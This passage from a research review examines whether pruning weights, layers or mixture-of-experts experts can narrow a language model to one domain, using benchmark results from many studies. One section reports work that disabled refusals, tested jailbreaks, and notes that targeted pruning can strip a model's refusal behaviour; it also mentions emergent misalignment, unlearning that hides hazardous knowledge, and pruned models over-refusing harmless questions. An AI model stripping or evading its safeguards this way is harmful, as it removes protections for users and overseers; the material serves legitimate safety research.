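where F is the average squared slope on the domain examples, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α is the size of the training step. If s is this slope multiplied by the weight's value, the final score is |s + ½s²|, and the lowest-scoring half of each layer goes.

General importance therefore acts as a multiplier. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 on medical text has an s of 0.1 and a score of 0.105 if it is unimportant for general text. If it is important enough for general text to triple the slope, s is 0.3 and the score is 0.345. But a weight with zero slope on medical text scores zero, however important it is for general text. So D-Pruner protects general language ability that medical text also uses, but not a weight that matters only for another subject, such as football.

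Zhang and colleagues report that removing half the weights gave results comparable to the full model's and better than those of rival pruning methods. The medical tests were predicting text from an internal medicine textbook, judging whether one clinical statement follows from another, answering research questions and summarising patients' questions. The legal tests were predicting legal text, answering questions about case holdings and summarising bills.

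Some of this success may reflect familiarity with the form of the questions, because the 1,000 calibration examples came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, except for the two text-prediction tests. The margin over rival methods is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reported perplexities of 44.56 on medical text and 215.13 on legal text for the rival method LLM-Pruner at the same 50% cut of Llama-2-7B. *All-in-One Tuning and Structural Pruning for Domain-Specific LLMs* (2024) reports 13.67 and 7.97 for the same method, and suggests that the gap may come from differences in how the two teams calculated the error and set up the training. LLM-Pruner also deletes whole structures, which usually does more harm than deleting the same number of scattered weights.

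The larger problem for studying narrowing is that all seven test sets are medical or legal. Zhang and colleagues use "generality" to mean good performance on several kinds of task within the domain, not ability outside it. The scoring formula gives some reason to expect that a medical model pruned this way would lose much of its knowledge of history or its ability to code, but these tests can't confirm it.

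### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (April 2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted far less of the model and tested far more of its remaining abilities. They wanted to remove the ability to write harmful answers, such as malware or instructions for hurting someone, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. They deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model of 8 billion.

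They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For each weight w they then calculated

I(w) = w × (slope of the prediction error on the harmful answers).

This score is the gradient-based estimate that Michaud and colleagues used, except that it keeps its sign. A negative score marks a weight that helps to produce a harmful answer, and a positive score marks one that helps to prevent it. Orgad and colleagues took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that were also important for 412 ordinary instructions, and deleted the rest.

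To measure the effect of pruning, they attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals). An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a harmless reply) to 1 (a fully harmful and useful reply). Pruning sharply lowered the scores in all three models under the strongest attacks, which write the opening of the model's answer, delete its refusals, or do both. The table shows average scores before and after pruning for three other attacks.

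| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 fake examples of the model complying | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning gave the least protection against many fake examples in Llama and against further training in the largest Qwen model. With 16 fake examples, the pruned Llama model was no safer than the original.

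General ability declined little across 17 tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Instruction-following fell most, largely because the pruned models had become too cautious. They also refused more harmless questions about personal finance. Excess caution can't explain the main result, because when Orgad and colleagues removed the refusals as well, the models often answered harmful requests with repetitive nonsense.

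The choice of weights mattered. Deleting a random set of the same size, with weights of similar magnitude from the same parts of the model, changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less. In the Llama pruning for Python, random deletion eventually did as well as targeted deletion, but that comparison followed long retraining, unlike this one.

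Deleting a few weights chosen only from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These weights hardly overlapped with those that scored highest for answering trivia questions. The models therefore lost something like a general ability to carry out harmful requests, but they could still recognise such requests and explain why they were dangerous. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the right form but no usable content. Orgad and colleagues conclude that most of the underlying knowledge had survived, and they describe the work as insight into how models are organised, not as a defence ready for use.

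Orgad and colleagues ran a control experiment that matters more for domain pruning than their main result, because removing a domain means removing knowledge. They used the same procedure on factual knowledge, choosing weights by their importance for 1,000 trivia questions. This time the pruning did not isolate the target ability. As factual accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models. Recalling facts probably relies on basic language mechanisms that everything else uses too. Trivia covers every subject at once, so the experiment doesn't show that chemistry alone would be equally hard to remove.

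Training may explain the difference. Models that had gone through safety training gave a much better trade-off between harmfulness and general ability than versions trained only to predict text. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage, the separation went beyond refusal only once training taught the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. An instruction-trained Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no separation once its refusals were gone. Safety training repeatedly teaches a model to treat harmful requests differently from others, but ordinary training doesn't do this for chemistry or French. The group lasso result on the toy network also suggests that a skill can be removed cleanly only if training separates it from other skills first.

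Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning can limit how far later training generalises. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They identified a small set of weights involved in this spread and deleted them before fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but they misbehaved less elsewhere.

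Targeted pruning can also make a model less safe. Orgad and colleagues used it as an attack to delete a model's refusal behavior, and anyone with a model's weights can do the same.

### Does a neuron have one main job?

How far better scoring could improve these cuts depends partly on what a single neuron does. The standard view is that many neurons are polysemantic, which is discouraging. Anthropic (2023) concluded from this that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network, citing a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) took the same position, that each neuron contributes to several features and that which ones depends on the context.

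Several researchers challenged that view the same year. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle a model's activity. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped present that evidence originally.

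The essay counts each neuron as two poles, its positive and its negative outputs. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In Cammarata's view, most apparent mixtures are a main job with offshoots. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as well, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata also retrained Inception-style image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller models covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

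The 90% figure depends on how strong an output must be to count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both points and treats the number as a rough guide. Others are more doubtful. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

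Two papers from November 2026 supply more systematic evidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set all but the strongest 7.8% of expert-neuron outputs to zero at each token in a mixture-of-experts model, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that far outweighed the others, though some were mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

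The 7.8% is a share per token, and each token may use different neurons, so an operator would not necessarily be able to delete the other 92%. The figure also comes from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Within the Gemma 3 family of dense models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A whole domain presumably needs more neurons than a single token does.

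### What this means for the precision of neuron pruning

If most neurons have one main function, a good score should identify the chemistry neurons, and deleting them should mainly reduce ability in chemistry and related subjects. Deleting the Titanic neuron would remove a little knowledge of other ships and none of tax law. Larger models should allow more precise deletions because their neurons have more specific functions. If features instead overlap across many neurons, every deletion would also harm unrelated subjects, and the damage would grow with the number of neurons deleted. In that case, it would be better to remove patterns that span many neurons, as Goodfire did with pronouns and emoticons.

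The pruning experiments fit the first account in some respects. Selective pruning worked better on larger models, and Orgad and colleagues also found cleaner separation in larger models. Python was hard to separate from other code, as expected if related skills share neurons. But the 20% loss on general text in OPT fits both accounts, because Pochinkov and Schoots reported only a single average. Breaking that loss down by subject would help decide between them. Losses concentrated in mathematics and technical writing would support the first account, while losses spread across subjects such as cookery and law would support the second.

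Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one function may still be used in many domains. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist, though never for both at once. Deleting it to remove hacking knowledge would also damage some knowledge of the Bible. Pruning therefore depends on whether all of a neuron's uses fall inside the target domain, which neither the 90% nor the 1% figure measures.

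Facts are also hard to remove in isolation. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. To remove what a model knows about a nerve agent, an operator might therefore have to delete neurons for enzymes, muscles and poisons, which the model also needs for medicine. Choosing better units to delete would not solve this, because the subjects themselves share these concepts.

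Readable neurons may be more useful for checking what pruning removed than for choosing what to prune. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. It compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The same comparison could show whether a model pruned for Python still has its chemistry neurons, before anyone uses compute to try to retrain the chemistry.

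## Dropping whole layers

Dropping a layer is much less selective than deleting the neurons a skill uses, because every token passes through every layer, whatever the subject. A layer could still matter more for one domain than for another, and some methods are based on that assumption when selecting layers to drop.

### Why a model can lose a layer

Each layer only adds a correction to its input, so the model's final list of numbers is its starting list plus the sum of all the corrections. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use this sum to predict which layers can be deleted with little damage. Each layer computes its correction from the running total, so deleting one changes the input of every later layer. If the corrections were independent, losing a few of many would hardly change the sum. Because they are not, the damage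 should stay small only if the deleted layer barely changed the total. Deleting an early layer should also do more harm than deleting a late one, because more layers follow it.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned the same idea into a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average over tokens of cos(layer's input, layer's output)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the input is (4, 3), which has length 5. A layer that outputs (3, 4) has a cosine of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A layer that outputs (0, 5) has a cosine of 0.6 and scores 0.4. The method deletes the lower-scoring layer first. The score ignores length, so a layer that doubled the input to (8, 6) would score zero even though its correction was as long as the input.

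Late layers tend to score low. Men and colleagues show that in a newly initialised model of the usual design, the running total grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each correction stays about the same size. A correction at layer 64 therefore has about a quarter of the relative effect of one at layer 4. Trained models show the same pattern, except that the last layer is important. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives another reason why late layers are easier to remove. It found that the computations in the second half of a model depend very little on each other, although nearly all layers matter for the token being predicted.

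### Steady test scores and failing summaries

Men and colleagues scored layers on a sample of books, then removed layers making up about a quarter of each of four models, without retraining. The table shows the results on MMLU and on XSum, a test of summarising news articles.

| Model | Weights removed | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
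| Baichuan2-7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

(The paper's introduction gives the pruned Llama-2-13B's MMLU score as 52.2, not 54.7.) The smaller Llama kept 93% of its above-chance MMLU score but could no longer summarise. In a version of that model with weights compressed to save memory, the same cut left MMLU unchanged at about 43% but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8.

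Gromov and colleagues tested models of 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They removed a run of consecutive layers whose input and output were similar, then retrained briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. In the Llama-2 models, MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until 45 to 55% of the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Prediction error on web text rose slowly and steadily, even at the point where MMLU scores dropped.

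Other abilities were less robust. Removing any number of layers from Llama-2-70B lowered its scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Men and colleagues suspected that written answers suffer because errors accumulate from one token to the next, but this can't explain the drop on HellaSwag, which requires no writing. When Gromov and colleagues had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy again stayed fairly flat. They concluded that early layers probably store much of the knowledge while later layers do higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning. They left open whether different kinds of questions fail at different depths, though they could have looked directly for layers that serve particular domains by splitting the MMLU results by subject.

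Even the stability of MMLU scores depends on the model. In *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning* (2025), Wibowo, Song and colleagues applied their own implementation of ShortGPT to newer models, again removing a quarter of the layers without retraining. MMLU fell from 63.6% to 32.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, a retained share of 19%, and from 71.9% to 26.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, a retained share of 3%. The newer models may have lost more because they have less redundancy. Gromov and colleagues suggested that small models trained on a lot of text for their size may have fewer weights to spare.

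### Arithmetic, brackets and long reasoning

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several instruction-trained models to study the effect on reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% on GSM8K. Retraining all its remaining weights on GSM8K's training questions, with answers written by the unpruned model, raised its score only to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Multiple-choice ability was easier to restore. After retraining on general instructions, a Llama model with the same share of layers removed kept 91.4% of its original average score on multiple-choice tests, although that figure includes points a model could get by guessing.

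The researchers then deleted one layer at a time. At certain depths, math and coding scores fell sharply while the text remained fluent, so the failures were not due to garbled writing. The pruned models made elementary mistakes. One correctly set up a word problem about chickens and eggs, then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Another opened a square bracket in a line of code and closed it with a round one.

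Shrestha and colleagues used a simpler test to separate arithmetic from the writing of long answers. They gave the models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit and the model only has to rank that digit first. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy across three model families was 29%, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Retraining recovered only part of the loss. The layers that mattered most for arithmetic were in the middle of Llama but deeper in Qwen, so it is too simple to say that reasoning happens in the late layers.

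Much more retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and still had not recovered simple arithmetic. Its developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, so the loss is probably not permanent, but undoing it takes a lot of training.

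Long reasoning is even more fragile. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, studied two models trained to reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. Such models normally do better when they have more tokens to think with. Removing two or three layers from Qwen3-8B ended that benefit and sharply lowered its scores on hard mathematics and science questions. Removing a single layer from s1.1-7B did substantial damage. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined only gradually as layers were removed, so a developer who checked MMLU alone could easily miss the problem.

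Many of the pruned models got stuck repeating themselves. Wang, Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated some 30-token passage at least ten times. The share of looping answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 10% to 40% when they used ShortGPT to remove one layer, and to 100% when they removed two. Retraining on worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the reasoning. On one competition problem, the pruned s1.1-7B correctly found that it needed the prime 17, then repeated the same statement about 17 over and over. After retraining, it no longer looped but chose the prime 11 and answered 5 instead of the correct 110.

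The same team also deleted each layer in turn and measured performance on competition mathematics. Deleting almost any layer hurt performance, so a layer that looks redundant on a knowledge test may still be needed for long calculations.

### Choosing layers for a domain

The layers dropped in these experiments were chosen by position or by using general text. If some layers mainly serve one domain, using that domain's data to choose which layers to drop should preserve ability in that domain better than other abilities.

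Choosing which layers to drop based on a task can preserve performance on that task. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) removes layers that are irrelevant or harmful to a given task, without retraining. Across nine tasks and five model families, the shortened models matched or beat the full ones on the task used to choose the layers. *TrimLLM* (2024) fine-tunes the model on a domain's data and drops a layer after each pass, because removing many at once generally gives bad results. With this method, a loss of ability outside the domain could come from the missing layers or from the narrow training.

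A pruned model that still does well on the chosen task hasn't necessarily been narrowed to that task's subject, because tasks also differ in the processing they need. Sorting film reviews into positive and negative requires no arithmetic, so removing a layer that helps with arithmetic could weaken calculation in every subject, including film finance, without lowering the score. The same problem affects the comparison in *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026), which scores layers separately on mathematical prompts and on others, such as requests to describe an image. A difference between the two scores could reflect either subject matter or the amount of calculation involved.

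Few studies that choose which layers to drop for one domain report the effect outside it. The clearest off-domain figures come from comparing languages, because the same kind of text can be used for each. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, Pandhare and Dhoka (2026) calculated Block Influence on Wikipedia articles in English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil. The layer rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between English and the other languages, but late layers scored 21 to 56% higher on the Indian languages. Scores from English text therefore understated how much some late layers mattered for the other languages.

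Using text from one domain to choose which layers to remove can do extra harm elsewhere. When Pandhare and Dhoka removed six of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, perplexity on Hindi, Marathi and Tamil rose by an average of 89% if they chose the layers with English text, but by 31% if they used equal amounts of English, Hindi and Marathi. Tamil benefited too, even though they used no Tamil text to choose the layers, which suggests that the layers spared by the mixed sample were useful to several languages.

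Llama-3.2-1B behaved differently when two of its 16 layers were removed. Choosing the layers with the mixed sample helped Hindi and Marathi but left Tamil perplexity about 17.5 times as high as choosing them with the English sample did. Both choices did worse on average than removing two layers at random. The similarity score was evidently a poor guide to which layers mattered for any language in such a small model.

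Wibowo and colleagues tested larger models and measured question answering as well as perplexity. They removed eight layers one at a time, using one of ten languages both to choose each layer and to retrain the model after each deletion. The average score on six multilingual tests fell from 59.0 to between 46.1 and 48.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 62.5 to between 44.8 and 46.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of language changed either model's average by at most 2.5 points. If layers held separate languages, the ten versions of each model should have differed much more.

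The results for individual languages don't consistently show models keeping their own language and losing the others, a pattern that an average could hide. Using Arabic in Llama, or English in Qwen, left the model worse at answering questions in that language than pruning without retraining. The choice of language did matter at some stages. After three deletions, for example, the English and Chinese versions of Llama differed by about 20 points on a test of answering questions from a passage. The experiment used the same language to choose layers and to retrain, so it doesn't show how much of that gap came from the choice of layers.

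### Domains or shared processing?

On this evidence, dropping layers mostly removes processing that many domains share. The same cuts damage arithmetic, bracket matching and long reasoning, which chemistry, accounting and programming all need. Choosing layers with data from one language changes how much the others lose, but it has not produced a model that keeps one language and loses the rest. Domain data can still slightly affect which layers are chosen, and a model's apparently redundant layers are not fixed. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the redundant layers of Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the calibration objective.

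Layer dropping is a poor way to build a safe specialist model because, in the models where MMLU held up, it left factual recall largely intact but damaged the ability to work through a problem. A coding model shortened this way might still recall a toxin's properties but fail to write a working program. It would also be worse at planning a synthesis, which has some safety value, but only because it would be worse at planning in general.

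The evidence about subjects, as opposed to languages, is still indirect. A better test would use biology text to choose which layers to remove from one copy of a model and legal text to choose the same number from another, then compare both copies on biology and legal questions of similar difficulty. If each copy kept its own subject and lost the other, that would mean some layers are more specialised than the present results suggest.

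## DeepSeek-R1 with half or a quarter of its experts

Deleting an expert affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it. If the router sends chemistry and coding to different experts, deleting experts should separate subjects better than dropping layers does. In *Task-Specific Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a small MoE model on one language task at a time and dropped experts during training until each MoE layer had one left of its original 32. They report keeping 99.3% of the benefits of the MoE model, which matches the ratio of the two models' average scores on their main set of tests. But the full model beat a comparable dense model by 1.48 points, and the single-expert version kept only 0.84 points of that lead, or 57%.

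In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) similarly pruned a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1, without any fine-tuning. R1 is public, has 671 billion weights, and reasons at length before it answers. Each of its MoE layers has 256 experts, and the router uses eight per token. Earlier research on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, had found that its routing depended mostly on syntax rather than subject. Dong and colleagues expected R1's many smaller experts to be more specialised.

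They also wanted R1 to run on fewer servers. It takes about 750 gigabytes even at eight bits per weight, so it needs two servers with eight graphics processors each. With half its experts, it fits on one. Their method, EASY-EP, roughly tripled how much text R1 could produce on the same hardware, largely because processors in different servers no longer had to exchange data.

### Finding a domain's experts from 25 examples

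EASY-EP starts with 25 questions in the target domain. R1 answers them, and the questions and answers form the calibration set. R1 then processes this text once while the program records which experts the router selects in each layer, along with their gate values and outputs. EASY-EP keeps the 128 or 64 highest-scoring experts in each layer and removes the rest.

Twenty-five examples provide enough data because R1 can write thousands of tokens of reasoning for a single question, and the router selects experts separately for every token in every MoE layer. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by their gate values on coding problems, five examples identified over 90% of the important experts and 25 identified 99%. A single example produced a worse model because the chosen experts were too specific to that problem.

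The selection also carries over to other tests in the same domain. Among four sets of competition mathematics problems, any two shared more than 84% of their top 128 experts. Two random selections of 128 from the 256 experts would share about 50%, so the agreement is strong, but less so than 84% suggests.

However, the choice of experts depends on the kind of text as well as its subject. Dong and colleagues repeated the pruning with several kinds of calibration text, always keeping 128 experts per layer.

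| Calibration text | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with R1's answers | 79.17 | 61.11 | 70.12 |
| Questions alone | 66.00 | 50.90 | 70.81 |
| Training text from the same domain | 29.33 | 38.32 | 66.16 |
| General web text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 28.92 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ordinary mathematical text was a poor substitute for R1's own solutions, presumably because solving a problem uses experts that processing mathematical text doesn't. For science the difference was small. A "mathematics model" made this way is a model for solving competition problems in R1's style, and it might be worse at other mathematical tasks, such as explaining a proof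 to a student.

### The score

For each expert i, EASY-EP adds up the following product over all tokens t in the calibration set:

score(i) = Σ gᵢ(t) × ‖eᵢ(t)‖ × s(t), where s(t) = 1 − cos(h(t), h̃(t)).

The first two factors are the gate value and the size of the expert's output, as in REAP, the method of Lasby and colleagues. Their product is the size of what the expert adds to the layer's output. The third factor, the token change, is one minus the cosine similarity between the token's numbers before and after the selected experts' additions. ShortGPT uses the same measure for whole layers, but here it is applied to one token at a time. If the experts barely alter a token's direction, it hardly matters which experts processed that token.

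Suppose there are three experts and two tokens, and the router picks two experts for each token. The experts change the first token very little (0.01) and the second much more (0.20).

| Expert | First token | Second token | EASY-EP score | Sum of gate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.016 | not selected | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.004 | 0.6 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.8 |
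| C | not selected | 0.4 × 4 × 0.20 = 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.4 |

Gate values alone would rank C last, but EASY-EP ranks it first because C adds a lot to a token that the layer changes substantially. The score is a sum over all tokens, so unlike REAP's average, it is also higher for experts that the router uses often.

These refinements matter most when many experts are removed. With 64 experts per layer, R1 scored 72.67 on AIME 2024 when EASY-EP chose the experts and 2.67 when they were chosen by the sum of their gate values. Combining the gate value with either the output size or the token change raised the score to at least 65, though coding did better with both.

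Keeping the experts that the router picks most often works even worse at the milder cut, leaving R1 with 40% of its average score at 128 experts. *Revisiting SMoE Language Models by Evaluating Inefficiencies with Task Specific Expert Pruning* (Sarkar, Lausen and colleagues) reports a similar weakness in much smaller models. A model cut from 32 experts per layer to the eight that a task used most, then fine-tuned, did worse on all six test tasks than a model trained with eight experts from the start.

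Testing combinations of experts directly would be more reliable but is impractical at this scale. Trying every combination of 128 experts out of 256 would take over 10⁷⁵ evaluations per layer, and even a greedy search would take about 25,000. EASY-EP needs only one pass over the calibration text.

### How well the target ability survives

The table gives the main in-domain results. Each pruned row combines several models, because Dong and colleagues made separate versions for mathematics, coding, science and operating a computer, and tested each on its own domain. HMMT is another mathematics competition. In the agent test, the model has to complete tasks by using a computer's operating system.

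| Experts per layer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (full model) | 78.00 | 65.33 | 45.33 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 40.51 |
| 128 | 80.67 | 66.67 | 48.33 | 61.11 | 70.12 | 37.92 |
| 64 | 72.67 | 55.33 | 36.00 | 42.51 | 67.47 | 27.26 |

With half the experts, every version scores close to the full model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the small gains in mathematics may come from removing irrelevant experts, but chance could explain them equally well. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and they ran it five times, so the rise from 78.00 to 80.67 amounts to four more correct answers out of 150. Over 32 runs, the full model scored 77.08 and the pruned one 79.17.

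With a quarter of its experts, DeepSeek-R1 keeps 93% of its original score on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, but only 67% on coding and on the agent test. On HMMT, a harder mathematics competition than AIME, it keeps 79%. It is therefore hard to judge what a domain requires from one test, since a mathematics model that looks nearly intact on AIME may have lost a fifth of its score on a harder competition.

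The science result may be flawed because some of the GPQA-Diamond test questions may have been in the calibration set. The 25 science examples came from GPQA-Main, which includes all of GPQA-Diamond. The effect is probably small, because the method uses the examples only to rank experts and doesn't train on the answers.

### What each version lost outside its domain

Dong and colleagues then tested the mathematics, coding and science versions, each with 128 experts per layer, on one another's domains. For comparison, the table below includes two versions from their main results, one that kept the best experts for all the domains combined and one that kept 128 at random. The retained shares in brackets are based on a guessing score of 25% on GPQA-Diamond and zero elsewhere, and on 78.00 as the full model's AIME score.

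| Experts chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | 78.00 | 63.32 | 70.91 | 40.51 |
| Mathematics | 79.17 (102%) | 46.11 (73%) | 46.91 (48%) | 3.47 (9%) |
| Coding | 38.00 (49%) | 61.11 (97%) | 39.90 (32%) | 15.97 (39%) |
| Science | 64.64 (83%) | 53.59 (85%) | 70.12 (98%) | 4.17 (10%) |
| All domains combined | 80.67 (103%) | 58.38 (92%) | 70.51 (99%) | 34.72 (86%) |
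| Nothing (random) | 8.33 (11%) | 20.96 (33%) | 41.41 (36%) | 7.64 (19%) |

Pruning narrows the model to the chosen domain. Each version keeps nearly all of its ability in its own domain and loses ability in every other one, and the order of the losses depends on which domain was used to choose the experts. General damage can't produce that pattern, and the losses aren't caused by 128 experts being too few for four domains, since the combined version retained at least 86% of its ability in each.

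The narrowing is also far from complete. The mathematics version still solved 46% of programming problems, a capable performance by most standards, and the science version kept more than 80% of its ability in both mathematics and coding. Drexler's case for narrow systems requires that an ability be absent, which these figures do not show.

Comparison with the random version helps to interpret the largest losses. The coding version did about as badly on science questions as the random one (39.90 against 41.41), and the mathematics and science versions did slightly worse than the random one on the agent test. In these cases, choosing experts for one domain did not protect ability in the other. It helped a lot in some other cases, and the science version kept roughly eight times as much mathematical ability as the random one.

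I would not read the mathematics version's 3.47 on the agent test as a loss of knowledge about computers.

The same version still wrote correct programs at 73% of the full model's rate. The agent test also requires a model to issue commands in a set format, read the results and continue over several steps, which none of the mathematics examples involve. Pruning may have damaged the model's ability to follow this routine without removing the knowledge needed for the tasks. Reading the failed attempts, or fine-tuning briefly on the command format alone, would help to test this explanation.

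Pruning to one domain removes less ability in neighbouring subjects. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the science version scored 75.88, against 46.43 for the mathematics version and 41.79 for the coding version. The science version's calibration questions covered biology, chemistry and physics, which evidently preserved much of its medical ability too. An operator who wanted a chemistry assistant with little medical knowledge would need much narrower calibration questions, and even those might not be enough. The choice of domain made little difference on a finance exam, where the science, mathematics and coding versions scored 58.20, 53.00 and 57.50.

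The removal is incomplete partly because so many experts are kept. Since 64 per layer preserve 93% of the AIME 2024 score, the 128-expert mathematics version has more than it needs, and some of the extra experts serve coding. The 64-expert version, the cut most relevant to safety, would presumably be narrower, but the cross-domain results cover only the 128-expert versions.

Specialising has little benefit for an operator who only wants to save memory. The combined version of R1 averaged 57.60 across the six main tests, against 60.80 for the separate specialists. In DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model without R1's training in long reasoning, the combined version scored slightly higher than the specialists, at 54.92 against 54.12 across eight tests. Most researchers regard the loss of ability outside the chosen domain as a defect. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example,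 deliberately keeps a set of experts with complementary functions, and reports gains over earlier methods of 7.24% on general tasks and 8.92% on specialised ones.

Weaker evidence from smaller models suggests the same. In *Cluster-Driven Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) group similar experts and delete the redundant groups. A model they pruned for coding scored 29% on high-school mathematics questions, barely above guessing, compared with 40% for their standard method. One pruned for mathematics scored 39% on high-school computer science, compared with 53%. In *Domain-Specific Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to medicine and reported notably good results within that field.

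### Deleting the experts that only one domain uses

Dong and colleagues also pruned in the opposite direction, deleting the experts that ranked in the top 128 by gate value for one domain but not for either of the other two.

| Experts deleted | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 63.32 | 70.91 |
| Specific to mathematics | 67.33 | 65.27 | 69.19 |
| Specific to coding | 78.67 | 55.68 | 71.72 |
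| Specific to science | 79.33 | 61.07 | 59.09 |

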